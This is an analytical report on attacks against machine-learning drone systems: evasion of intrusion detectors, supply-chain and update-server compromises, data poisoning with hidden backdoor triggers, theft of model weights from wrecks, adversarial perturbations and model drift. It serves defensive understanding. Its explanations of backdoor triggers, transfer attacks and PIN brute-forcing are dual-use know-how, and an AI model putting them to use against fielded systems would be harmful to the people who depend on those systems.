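In *Impact of Query and Non-Query Black-Box Evasion Attacks on UAV Intrusion Detection*, Aboelmagd, Mishra and colleagues tested evasion attacks by attackers who did not know the detection model. They trained five intrusion detectors on flights of a DJI Tello EDU, a small educational drone. Each sample contained 31 values from the flight, such as position and velocity, and 34 from the network traffic. In the flights under attack, a second computer fed the drone false position data and pushed it off its path.

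The researchers then altered samples to get them past the detectors. In some attacks, they designed the alterations to fool substitute models, trained on public data from a similar Tello experiment, and relied on the same samples fooling the real detectors. In others, they sent many altered samples to the real detector and used its outputs to improve the next attempt.

| Detector | Ordinary attacks detected | Lowest rate, substitute model | Lowest rate, repeated queries |
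|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a vote among decision trees) | 94.4% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Support vector machine (a boundary between classes) | 95.9% | 36.2% | 36.1% |
| Basic neural network | 99.4% | 76.7% | 47.5% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 54.2% | 43.2% |
| Recurrent network (tracks changes over time) | 99.6% | 34.8% | 32.0% |

A detector that catches 99% of known attacks can miss two thirds of those designed to evade it. Aboelmagd and colleagues conclude that deep models withstand evasion better than simpler ones. Their conclusion rests largely on the random forest, which had only five trees, each at most two decisions deep. The support vector machine, also a simpler model, had a slightly better worst result than the recurrent network, a deep model.

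They also call the query attacks the more realistic threat. This seems doubtful for a military drone in flight, because the enemy doesn't see whether an alarm went off. Someone with a captured drone could practise on its detector, but practising on a substitute model worked almost as well against three of the five detectors.

All the tests used recorded data. The paper's formulas apply the alterations to normal readings, and the researchers did not check whether the altered readings would push a real drone off course, so some of the "missed attacks" may have been harmless. The experiment is good evidence that these detectors are easy to confuse, but weaker evidence that an attacker could steal or crash a drone this way.

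### The ground station

The ground station holds passwords, mission plans and video, and an intruder who reaches the flight controls may be able to command the aircraft. On 15 September 2011, the US Air Force found malware at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews remotely flew drones over Afghanistan. Shachtman (2011) reported in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell* that the malware recorded pilots' keystrokes, that the base did not disclose the infection for two weeks, and that the Air Force's network defenders learned of it from his news blog.

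The Air Force disputed part of this. Its statement, quoted in Nextgov's *Air Force disputes drone virus reports* (2011), called the malware a "credential stealer", which takes login details, and said technicians had found it on portable hard drives. A longer version of the statement, in Dark Reading's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations*, said the malware infected a ground support system separate from the flight controls and had no function for transmitting data or video. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Treating a Virus* reported that General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, said the virus came "from the wild", probably when someone changed a hard drive. That suggests an ordinary infection rather than an attack aimed at drones. Neither version involves machine learning or the loss of an aircraft.

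The same malware could do more damage today because ground networks also hold training images and model weights. An intruder with a stolen password might copy the weights and gain white-box knowledge without capturing a drone, or change the labels on images before the next round of training.

Ukraine's Delta, where analysts log targets for strike crews, is a valuable system of this kind. In 2022 Ukraine accused Russian hackers of preparing malware to steal information from it. Ukrainian officials said they stopped the malware campaign at the preparation stage but that attacks on Delta continue, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*.

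### Flight software and the surge in known flaws

A drone's firmware connects its hardware to the programs that fly it. Rout and Kumar (2025) note in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* that a firmware flaw can affect the drone's performance, safety and security. An attacker who exploits such a flaw may be able to crash the drone, read its data or change its behaviour.

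Deep learning usually adds a second, more powerful computer with its own operating system, camera drivers and code for running neural networks. This is much more software than a flight controller needs, and any of it may contain mistakes. Engineers can limit the danger by letting the second computer send only a few kinds of steering command to the first. (For small, critical programs they can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code has certain properties.)

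People are now finding such mistakes much faster. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published software flaws in 2026 by 13 November. A separate count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of these flaws, by VulnCheck's count. The rate is similar for flaws found by AI. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 1,061 of them, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%.

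If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4% while the number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Estimates of the actual increase in exploitation differ. Cisco Talos, another security group, found that published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google put the growth in exploitations at almost 100% (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*).

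The figures for recent flaws may also rise, because a flaw published in November has had little time to appear on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives the median time from publication to listing as 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

These counts cover software of all kinds, and probably seldom include military flight code. They are more relevant to the general-purpose software around a model. Garrity (2026), in *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, counted nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, of which 28 were in AI products, including tools for building models. The risk from a flaw depends heavily on where the software runs. An attacker may be unable to reach a flawed library on a drone with no link, but might reach the same library on a training server connected to the internet.

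### The update server

Someone who controls the server that distributes drone software can stop the updates or, much worse, send out a harmful one. The best-documented case involves "1001", a modified firmware for Chinese-made DJI drones that a Russian volunteer group makes for military use. The firmware removes flight limits, hides the drone from some detection equipment and allows flight without GPS. Published descriptions of it don't mention machine learning.

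The group doesn't offer the firmware for download. Service centres install it from special laptops, called terminals, that receive new versions from the group's servers. In July 2025, unidentified hackers broke into those servers, displayed false messages on the terminals and shut the system down, The Record reported. The developers told operators to disconnect their terminals as a precaution.

The attack does not seem to have changed the firmware itself. Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, writes that the developers checked the version installed during the week before the attack and found no changes. The attack did its damage by interrupting the use of the terminals. The developers' group claimed 100,000 modified drones in August 2024, 200,000 in early March 2025 and 250,000 at the end of May, from which Shakirov calculates a rate of 500 to 560 a day. Each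 day without terminals could therefore delay about that many drones, although some analysts doubt the group's totals and other modified firmware exists.

A similar attack had hit another Russian firmware project in February 2024, when users could not update their drone controllers. Neither attack required physical access to the drones. Ukrainian military intelligence claimed responsibility for the earlier attack and, Kyiv Post reported, also claimed that Russian troops lost access to their drones.

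Machine learning makes drones more dependent on servers like these, because models need frequent replacement as the battlefield changes. If each update has a small chance q that an attacker has tampered with it, the chance of at least one bad update in k updates is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 0.5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, one update a year gives a risk of about 1.5% over three years, and monthly updates raise it to 16.5%. The formula does not include the risk of skipping updates, which leaves a drone with known flaws and an outdated model.

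A model update is also harder to inspect than an update to ordinary code. A programmer can compare two versions of a program and read the lines that changed. Retraining may change millions of weights slightly, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the model now ignores trucks with a white stripe. A digital signature can prove that the file came from the developers and that nobody altered it in transit, but it can't show whether someone had already tampered with the developers' own computers or data.

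### Borrowed code

Most teams build their vision software with packages that other people maintain, so an attacker who compromises one package may reach everyone who installs it. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular Python package for object detection. The company that makes it also published YOLOv5, the design that the V2U reportedly runs.

*Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), from PyPI, the public index where programmers download Python packages, explains how the attackers got in. Ultralytics used an automated system to build its package from source code. The attackers tampered with stored files that this system reused, so it built their code into two official releases. They then published two more releases using an old access token, a kind of password, that the project had never cancelled.

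*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the malicious packages were online for more than 12 hours and installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Neither account connects them to a military drone. But the same access could have let a more patient attacker copy training images or alter models on the developers' machines, which would probably be harder to notice than a miner, because a miner slows a computer down.

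Reading the public source code carefully would not have revealed the malicious code in the first two releases, because it was added later, during the build. PyPI recommends that developers fix the exact version of every package they use and check its digital fingerprint. A team that had done this before 4 December would have kept its old, clean version. But it would also have had to decide when to accept each later version, which is more work for people already trying to update models quickly.

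### Poisoned training data

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker corrupts the training data so that the developers unknowingly build a fault into the model. A crude attack mislabels many training examples to make the model less accurate overall, which ordinary testing should reveal.

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of trucks with a white stripe on the roof to a training set and labels them as empty ground. The network learns to treat the stripe as strong evidence that there is no truck. It still detects ordinary trucks, so its test results look normal. If one test picture in 1,000 shows a striped truck and the network misses all of them, its accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. If the test set contains no striped trucks, the backdoor doesn't affect the measured accuracy.

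For someone hiding a vehicle, a trigger trained into the model would have an advantage over a printed patch. The attacker chooses what the model learns to respond to, so the trigger can be a wide painted stripe, which may remain visible from much further away.

Getting the pictures into the training set is the difficult part. An enemy could infiltrate the volunteers and companies that help Avengers label its images, or steal one of their accounts. Otherwise, an enemy can stage scenes for the drones' cameras but doesn't control the labels, though realistic dummies might trick labellers into marking them as tanks.

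The attacker also has to paint the stripe on the vehicles, keep it secret and hope that later training doesn't remove the effect. Researchers have planted triggers in image models in the laboratory, but there seems to be no confirmed public case of an enemy poisoning a military drone's model. A successful attack might go unnoticed, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen.

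### Fewer jammed drones, more software to trust

After the infection at Creech, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Breaking Defense (2011) that moving towards more autonomous systems was one way to counter interference with remote control. Autonomy is a good defense against jamming, but it would not have kept out the Creech malware, which the Air Force found on portable drives. An autonomous drone still needs someone to load its maps, mission and model weights, and may need larger files than a drone that a pilot steers.

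The two kinds of attack also fail differently. A jammer affects the drones within its range, and the next unit along the front may fly normally. A bad update or library can affect every drone that uses it. Suppose jamming stops 300 of every 1,000 drones a month. Autonomy cuts this to 50, but adds a 1% chance each month that a software compromise disables all 1,000. The average monthly loss is then

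0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 59.5

drones, about a fifth of what it was. These numbers are invented, but any force that loses many drones to jamming will probably come out ahead on average. The average hides the worst month, however, and an attacker with a backdoor could save it for the day of an offensive. Using different software on different drones limits the damage, at the price of paying the fixed costs of a model more than once.

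Removing the link altogether gives the strongest protection against jamming and false commands. But the crew then can't call off a drone whose software has gone wrong, and the drone has to carry everything it needs for the mission, which an enemy may recover from the wreck.

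## What does an enemy gain from a captured drone?

An enemy can recover strike drones that fail to explode on arrival or that jamming brings down almost intact. Recovering one gives the enemy its hardware, and sometimes also its software, flight records and model weights.

Published examinations of wrecks show that investigators can usually identify the parts and sometimes read the software. There is much less public evidence that anyone has taken a working model from an enemy drone and used it. Stolen weights would help an opponent copy the model or fool it, but in a RAND experiment attackers did almost as much damage without them.

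### What survives a crash

A drone's computer stores its programs, model weights and maps in flash memory, which holds data without power. A crash may break the circuit board but leave the memory chip working. A technician can then remove the chip, read it with special equipment and rebuild the files.

*An integrated decision-tree framework for UAV forensic data recovery* tested data recovery on storage from civilian drones such as the DJI Phantom 4, using 23 physically damaged devices and 20 with corrupted files. Removing the chips recovered data from 92.3% of the damaged devices that had no encryption. That percentage doesn't match a whole number out of 23, so it probably describes a smaller group, such as 12 out of 13 devices. The success rate was about 90% for chips that had stayed below 130°C and under 5% for chips heated beyond 142°C, so a fire after a crash may do more than the impact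 to keep data from an enemy.

Baibussinov and colleagues worked in a clean room, with equipment costing about $28,000 and operators who needed more than 120 hours of training. A workshop near the front would probably do worse. The team also left out the storage formats common in military drones, and they call proprietary encryption an "insurmountable barrier".

An enemy could rebuild a captured drone's flight paths from recovered logs. The logs may be more urgent than the machine learning model, because a log that begins at take-off records the position of the launch site and perhaps of the crew.

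### What Ukraine learned from the V2U

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, published details of recovered V2U drones. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes an Nvidia Jetson Orin on a Chinese carrier board, a 128-gigabyte drive, a downward-facing laser rangefinder, and a router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile provider.

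The photographs are good evidence of which parts the drone carried, but what those parts did is partly inference. HUR suggested that the drone finds its position by comparing camera footage with images on the drive. The 128-gigabyte drive is large enough for this. At half a metre per pixel and three bytes per pixel, an uncompressed image of one square kilometre takes 12 megabytes, so the drive could hold images of about 10,700 square kilometres, or a square roughly 100 km on each side. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* adds that the drone had only one GPS module, which suggests that its designers did not expect to rely on satellite signals.

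The Jetson Orin shows that the V2U could run a neural network, but it doesn't show that the network chose targets. TechRadar noted that Ukraine's classification of the V2U as AI-enabled had not been independently confirmed. Reports also differ on the carrier board, which Militarnyi identifies as a Leetop A203 and Long War Journal and Bondar identify as an A603.

Recovered software can also reveal which versions of a drone the enemy is planning. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has inspected V2U drones, said that captured examples contained names for several versions. *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield* (Hubina, 2025) quotes him as listing an attack version, a reconnaissance version and a courier version still to come. He made this public in the same week that the reconnaissance version appeared on all fronts, so only the courier version was still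 a prediction.

In August 2026, Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin and unencrypted, readable object-recognition software in a drone wreck, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). Such code can show which classes of object the drone looks for and what it does after finding one. The finding comes from one side in the war, but it is better evidence of autonomy than a list of parts.

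Examining wrecks is now routine. *What a Russian Drone Sees* (Matiushenko) describes a Ukrainian electronic-warfare workshop that analyses the construction, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones almost without a break. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports that in October 2026 government researchers showed a reporter a navigation device from a Geran, a Russian long-range attack drone. The device, which they had found only a week or two earlier, measures the Earth's magnetic field. From such a find, defenders learn early that jamming satellite signals may work less well against the next Gerans.

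A captured drone's parts also reveal its suppliers. Bondar traced 705 AI-relevant components from Russian unmanned systems and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. This information can help governments enforce export controls, but it doesn't help anyone fool the drone.

### Copying the aircraft and copying the model

Ukrainian officials and manufacturers told CSIS that an adversary can replicate a hardware design within weeks, while encrypted software takes considerably longer. This claim is informed, but CSIS gives no measured times for replicating encrypted software, and some of its interviewees sell such products.

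The part about hardware is plausible for small drones made of commercial components. UNITED24 Media's *How Reverse-Engineered Russian Drones Ended Up Flying for Ukraine* describes a Czech company that supplies Ukraine with fibre-optic drones developed from captured Russian ones. Machine-vision hardware is cheap. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* reports that an earlier Ukrainian examination of a Russian FPV drone put the cost of its machine-vision module at $120 to $150.

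In December 2011, Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth surveillance drone. The United States acknowledged losing the aircraft, and President Obama asked for it back. How Iran captured it is still disputed. An Iranian engineer said Iran had jammed the drone's communications link and used false GPS signals to make it land, while American officials blamed a malfunction.

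Iran later released video that it said came from the captured drone's memory, and in 2014 it presented a copy that it said had flown. In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone with a very similar shape. The resemblance supports the claim that Iran copied the airframe, but there seems to be no public proof that it copied the sensors or software.

A neural network is much easier to copy than an airframe if the files are readable. The captor needs the weights, the network's design and a suitable computer. For a drone that runs YOLOv5 on a Jetson Orin, the design is public and the computer is sold commercially. The captor can copy the weights to thousands of drones without collecting or labelling any images.

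A copied model may not do what the captor wants. A Ukrainian detector trained to find Russian tanks is less useful to Russia, which wants to find Ukrainian vehicles. But the two armies use some of the same Soviet-designed equipment, and engineers can retrain a stolen network with fewer new images than they would need to train one from scratch. Navigation software and trackers are easier to reuse because they don't depend on recognizing a particular army's vehicles.

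The second use of stolen weights is to design attacks on the model. The captor can calculate patterns that mislead it. The captor can also test camouflage before risking a vehicle in the field, by photographing vehicles under different nets, paints and covers, running the pictures through the stolen model, and keeping whatever hides the vehicles best.

### What secrecy is worth: RAND's five attackers

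Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge matters. They trained a small convolutional network to sort pictures into ten classes, and it got 73% of unaltered test pictures right. They then attacked it five times, each time assuming the attacker knew something different.

All five attacks used the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to calculate small changes to every pixel:

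x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and L is the model's error. The sign of the derivative ∂L/∂x shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value by ε to increase the error.

Calculating the derivative takes the model's weights, so an attacker without them has to use a substitute model and rely on transfer.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack | Fall from 73% |
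|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% | 65 points |
| Network design and training data | 10% | 63 points |
| Network design only | 15% | 58 points |
| Training data only | 16% | 57 points |
| None of these | 18% | 55 points |

The attacker with no knowledge of the network did 85% as much damage as the one with full knowledge (55 points versus 65), which suggests that secrecy alone is weak protection. Networks trained for the same task on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features, so a change that misleads one often misleads another.

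An attacker gained three points from the design alone, two from the training data alone, and eight from both together. Having the weights as well added only two more. Since a wreck may contain the design and the weights but rarely the full training data, guarding the training server may matter as much as guarding the drone.

The gap looks larger when measured by how many pictures the model still recognised under attack. It recognised 18 in 100 when the attacker knew nothing about the model, more than twice the 8 in 100 it recognised when the attacker knew everything. If a drone gets several independent looks at a vehicle, that difference could determine whether the drone finds it.

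These numbers may not apply to a drone, for several reasons. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard research set of images only 32 pixels wide, and random guessing would score 10%. The attacker changed pixels directly, so printing, distance and weather could not weaken the attack. The substitute models were also similar to the target. Even when the attacker guessed the design wrongly, the substitute was still a convolutional network, with 32 hidden layers instead of 64.

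An enemy's pictures may differ much more from the originals. In a test meant to imitate this, the attacker's training images were blurred, and the attack left the target model with 20% accuracy instead of 18%. Blurring is a mild change compared with using another camera over another landscape.

The test may also understate the value of the weights because it used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. An attacker with a model's weights can take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one, which usually works better against that model. Zhang and colleagues caution that results may vary from case to case and recommend that the US Department of Defense repeat the test on models it uses.

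FlyTrap umbrella patterns designed for one tracker mostly failed against others, which is nearly the opposite of RAND's result. The exact model may therefore matter much more for an attack that has to work on a physical object at changing distances than it did in RAND's experiment.

Secrecy also makes an attack slower and more expensive. An attacker without the training data has to collect and label pictures, and may do so for the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues still advise protecting training data and design details for this reason. An armed force that learns of a theft can also replace the stolen model with a spare. But a model may still be vulnerable even if no drone carrying it has been captured.

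### Encryption when the key is on board

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. If the file is on a server, the owner can keep the key somewhere else. A drone that has to work without a communications link must carry everything needed to decrypt its model, so the protection depends mostly on where the key is stored.

| Where the key is | What a captor needs |
|---|---|
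| In ordinary storage, beside the model | A copy of the drive |
| In a protected chip | A way to break into the chip or the running computer |
| Only in working memory, loaded before take-off | A drone that still has power |
| With the crew, who enter it as a PIN | The PIN, or enough guesses |

A decryption key loaded into working memory before each flight normally disappears soon after the power fails. This protects the model's weights if the battery breaks off in a crash, but it does less if jamming forces the drone down with its battery still connected. The computer must also hold the weights in readable form to use them during the flight, so someone who gets control of the running computer may not need the key.

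CSIS reports that an enemy who captures a drone with the VGI-9 system can't use its targeting functions without the crew's PIN. That stops the enemy from flying the drone back at its owners, but they may still be able to read the files on its memory chip unless the software uses the PIN to encrypt them.

Even then, a short PIN is weak. Four digits give 10,000 possibilities, and a computer that tries one every tenth of a second can try them all in under 17 minutes. A protected chip can prevent this by erasing the key after, say, ten wrong guesses. The captor then has a 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%, chance of guessing the PIN.

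That sounds safe, but every drone of the same type usually carries the same weights, so the captor has to open only one. Suppose the captor recovers 1,000 intact drones over the course of a war. If each has its own random PIN, the chance of opening at least one is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If all 1,000 drones share one four-digit PIN, the captor is certain to find it by trying ten different guesses on each drone, which covers all 10,000 possibilities. If each drone has its own random four-digit PIN, the captor has a 63% chance of unlocking at least one. Using eight random digits instead would reduce that chance to about 0.01%.

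These numbers are only illustrations, and most strike drones don't survive intact. But armed forces lose drones in large numbers. Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day.

Encryption also doesn't hide what a model does. If the drone's computer still runs, the captor can feed it recorded or simulated video and note how it reacts. With enough examples, the captor can train a substitute model that behaves similarly and use it to design attacks.

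In December 2026, the Russian designer Dmitry Kuzyakin claimed to the state news agency TASS that his team had broken into the "brain" of the Hornet, a Ukrainian middle-strike drone, using neural-network hacking algorithms and simulated flights. He said the team made it carry out missions, including finding and destroying targets, until they understood how it worked. *Russian Engineers Hacked the Brain of the Ukrainian Drone "Hornet"* (Mironov, 2026) reports his claim that this gave them access to protocols and data libraries that the Ukrainian army used.

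The method is plausible, because a computer without an outside link may be unable to distinguish simulated video from a real flight. But the claim comes from an interested party in wartime, and having access to protocols and libraries isn't the same as having the weights.

### Malware and explosives in the wreck

A drone's owner can also make it dangerous for an enemy to examine by loading it with malware. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* relays a 2025 warning about such malware from a Russian project that trains drone operators, many of whom reuse drones brought down by jamming.

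The project described three variants. One burns out the USB port of a computer connected to the drone. Another blocks every attempt to install new software. The third stays hidden until a Russian crew flies the drone, then lets Ukrainians take control or reveals where the crew and its workshop are.

These claims come without confirmation from Ukraine. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* cites a social media video that also appears to come from Russian sources. Some version of the story is believable because the Russians had little obvious reason to invent a warning to their own operators. Blocking new software is a normal feature of many protected chips. Burning out a port probably takes altered wiring as well as code, because software alone can't normally raise the voltage a drone sends through a USB cable.

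The third variant would be the most valuable to Ukraine and the hardest to build. The drone would have to send its position over a link that Ukrainian forces could receive, without the new crew noticing. None of the three variants requires machine learning, and none prevents a laboratory from removing the memory chip and reading it without starting the drone.

Even if the warning is exaggerated, it may make captured drones slower to examine or reuse. The Russian project advised operators to check them with a USB analyser and disable all the other ports on the computer.

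Russian forces reportedly booby-trap some drones to keep Ukraine from gathering intelligence from them. Khomenko, in *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access*, cites a Telegram channel on explosive ordnance disposal, which reported that Ukrainian military engineers had found explosive traps wired to the satellite terminals of Molniya drones. A trap can destroy the memory chip along with the terminal, and can injure or kill the person who opens the case. It also adds weight and could harm the drone's own crew if it goes off before take-off.

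## What does it take to keep a model accurate after it is fielded?

Even if no enemy captures or hacks a model, it can become less accurate as conditions in the field move away from those in its training data. Engineers call this drift. Snow, a new camera, or a change in how the enemy hides its vehicles can cause it.

Using a model does not by itself change its weights, so a detector stored for a year goes out of date as fast as one that flies every day. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson instead describes drift as something that happens with use, saying that algorithms tend to become less accurate the more they are used.

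When a fielded model loses accuracy, the remedy is to retrain it on new images. A RAND experiment suggests that retraining can restore nearly all the lost accuracy, at least in a simple case. The least predictable part of the work is noticing that the model has begun to fail.

### Season, terrain and sensors

A model's overall accuracy is an average over the conditions it meets:

accuracy = Σ sᵢ × aᵢ

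Here sᵢ is the share of pictures taken in condition i, and aᵢ is the model's accuracy in that condition. Suppose a detector finds 90% of vehicles on green fields and 30% on snow. If 5% of the pictures show snow, it finds 87% of vehicles overall. In January, when 80% of the pictures show snow, it finds 42% with the same weights.

A network trained mostly on desert footage may learn to rely on a sharp outline against pale sand, which doesn't help in a forest. Avengers, the Ukrainian defence ministry's image-analysis team, therefore has labelling rules that cover season and image resolution, according to CSIS. Engineers can then find winter footage when they need it.

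A change of sensor can reduce a model's accuracy as much as a change of season. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article, describes a test of an experimental American target-recognition program. The program first used data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its own accuracy at 90%.

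Simpson gave no sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test doesn't show which change reduced accuracy the most. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but the original account described only a test.

The false confidence is easier to explain. Many networks produce a total zₖ for each class k and convert the totals into probabilities:

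pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

A model's confidence score is a poor way to detect drift, because the formula behind it doesn't measure how unfamiliar a picture is. If "missile" gets a total of 4.0 and "background" gets 1.8, the formula gives "missile" a probability of 90%. The probabilities always add up to one, even for a picture that resembles nothing in the training data. An analyst who trusted the Air Force program's score would expect about 10 errors in 100 answers but would get about 75.

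Simpson blamed the training data, and better data can be hard to get. A driverless-car company can send out a car to film more pedestrians, but an air force may have plenty of overhead imagery and few pictures of a Russian missile launcher from any other angle. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic images generated from real ones.

### Project Maven against human analysts

Project Maven, the American programme for finding objects in drone footage, had trouble from its first deployment. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, reports that special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some value from it. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed, but more than half of the early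 detections were wrong.

The most widely reported accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times' summary of the data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times doesn't give the analysts' rate in those conditions, so it is unclear whether the gap widened or the analysts did badly too. The figures are at least two years old.

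Snow caused problems in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped set up a cell in Europe to find Russian targets. Manson says in the interview with Bateman that Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The team gathered more satellite images, asked Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division for better algorithms, and retrained the models overnight using pictures of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv.

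Kraus writes that by May the corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, reaching 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. These numbers show that the system had become useful, but they don't measure the models' accuracy, because more imagery and more analysts would also raise the count.

A military can also lose the people who maintain its models, as happened with Maven. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for work that a team puts off and has to do later. In 2015, a group of Google engineers argued that machine learning creates extra technical debt because a model depends on data that can change even when the code does not. Google left Maven in 2019 after protests by its employees. The Maven team kept using Google's algorithms and had another company maintain them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its work for Maven.

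Retraining doesn't help when the outdated information is elsewhere in the system. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times cites a CNN report that US Central Command created the coordinates from old intelligence that didn't show the school. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and in March they were still waiting for an official explanation. If CNN's account is right, the error was in a record that people failed to update, and a better image model might not have prevented the strike.

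### When the enemy causes the drift

An enemy can also make a model outdated without intending to. In 2022, Avengers trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras along major roads, where Russian vehicles were traveling. After Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, few vehicles passed the cameras and the models became less useful. The team switched to drone footage, in which vehicles appear at many sizes and angles.

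More often, the enemy is trying to hide. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because "they are all still camouflaged". This is an estimate, but a drone manufacturer has little reason to understate what the technology can do. A year earlier, CSIS reported that AI software counters camouflage and decoys that deceive the human eye, but that the models need constant new data to do so. Both accounts could be true if a model can find vehicles under the nets in its training images but has trouble when the nets change.

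The radar experiment by Zhang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, simulated one full round of this contest. A synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into a picture. It can do this at night and through vegetation. Smooth metal objects appear bright, and a corner reflector, a cheap three-sided piece of metal, appears very bright. A foot-wide one can return as much energy as an object with a radar cross section of 500 square metres.

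The team measured the detector with mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 100. To count as correct, a detection needs the right vehicle type and an accurate box. Average precision is calculated for one type at a time, as in this small example:

1. The test pictures contain four tanks. The detector draws five boxes labelled "tank".
2. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right, wrong.
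3. At each right answer, the precision is the share of boxes so far that are right: 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4.
4. The detector never finds the fourth tank, which counts as 0.
5. The average precision for tanks is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69%.

The mAP is the mean of this figure over all vehicle types, so a mAP of 57% doesn't mean that the detector finds 57% of vehicles. Researchers use several slightly different versions of the calculation. Zhang and colleagues note that the same detector design scores 40 to 60 on a standard set of images.

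Their detector had to find and identify ten types of military vehicle. The researchers used an existing data set that places real radar images of the vehicles in larger radar scenes, because generating new radar images would have taken too much computing power.

| Test | mAP |
|---|---|
| Vehicles without reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors placed at random in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
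| The same reflectors, after retraining | 56% |

The reflectors worked only when they were on or near the vehicles. Retraining recovered 24 of the 25 lost points, so the enemy's advantage would have lasted only until the side using the model noticed and retrained it. The reflectors might have backfired, because bright spots in a radar image attract attention and simple software can find them.

This is encouraging for the side with the detector, but the case was easy because the engineers knew exactly what had changed and could add it to as many training images as they wanted. The enemy did not respond by moving the reflectors or using larger ones. Zhang and colleagues expect that a large enough reflector could hide a vehicle completely, and retraining would not help then because the image would contain no information about the vehicle. They also report no score for the retrained detector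 on vehicles without reflectors, so it is unclear whether retraining made it worse at detecting them.

### The upkeep cycle

Outside a simulation, an update takes seven steps.

| Step | Who usually does it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Drone crews, analysts, a monitoring team | Targets missed in the meantime |
| Collect footage | Reconnaissance crews, data engineers | Flights and storage |
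| Label it | Soldiers, volunteers or contractors | Hours of human work |
| Retrain | Machine learning engineers | Computing time and staff |
| Retest | Engineers or independent testers | A second set of labelled images |
| Approve | The responsible commander or agency | Delay, sometimes test flights |
| Distribute | Software teams, drone units | Handling each aircraft |

Zhang and colleagues at RAND give rough timescales, which they do not present as measurements, for answering an attack on an AI system. Developing a fix takes days to weeks, sending out new software takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. The time needed to notice the attack is "highly variable" and depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, and statistical alerts. The team compares the problem to the contest between radar and jamming in the Second World War, in which the side that recognised and replaced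 a defeated system faster gained an advantage.

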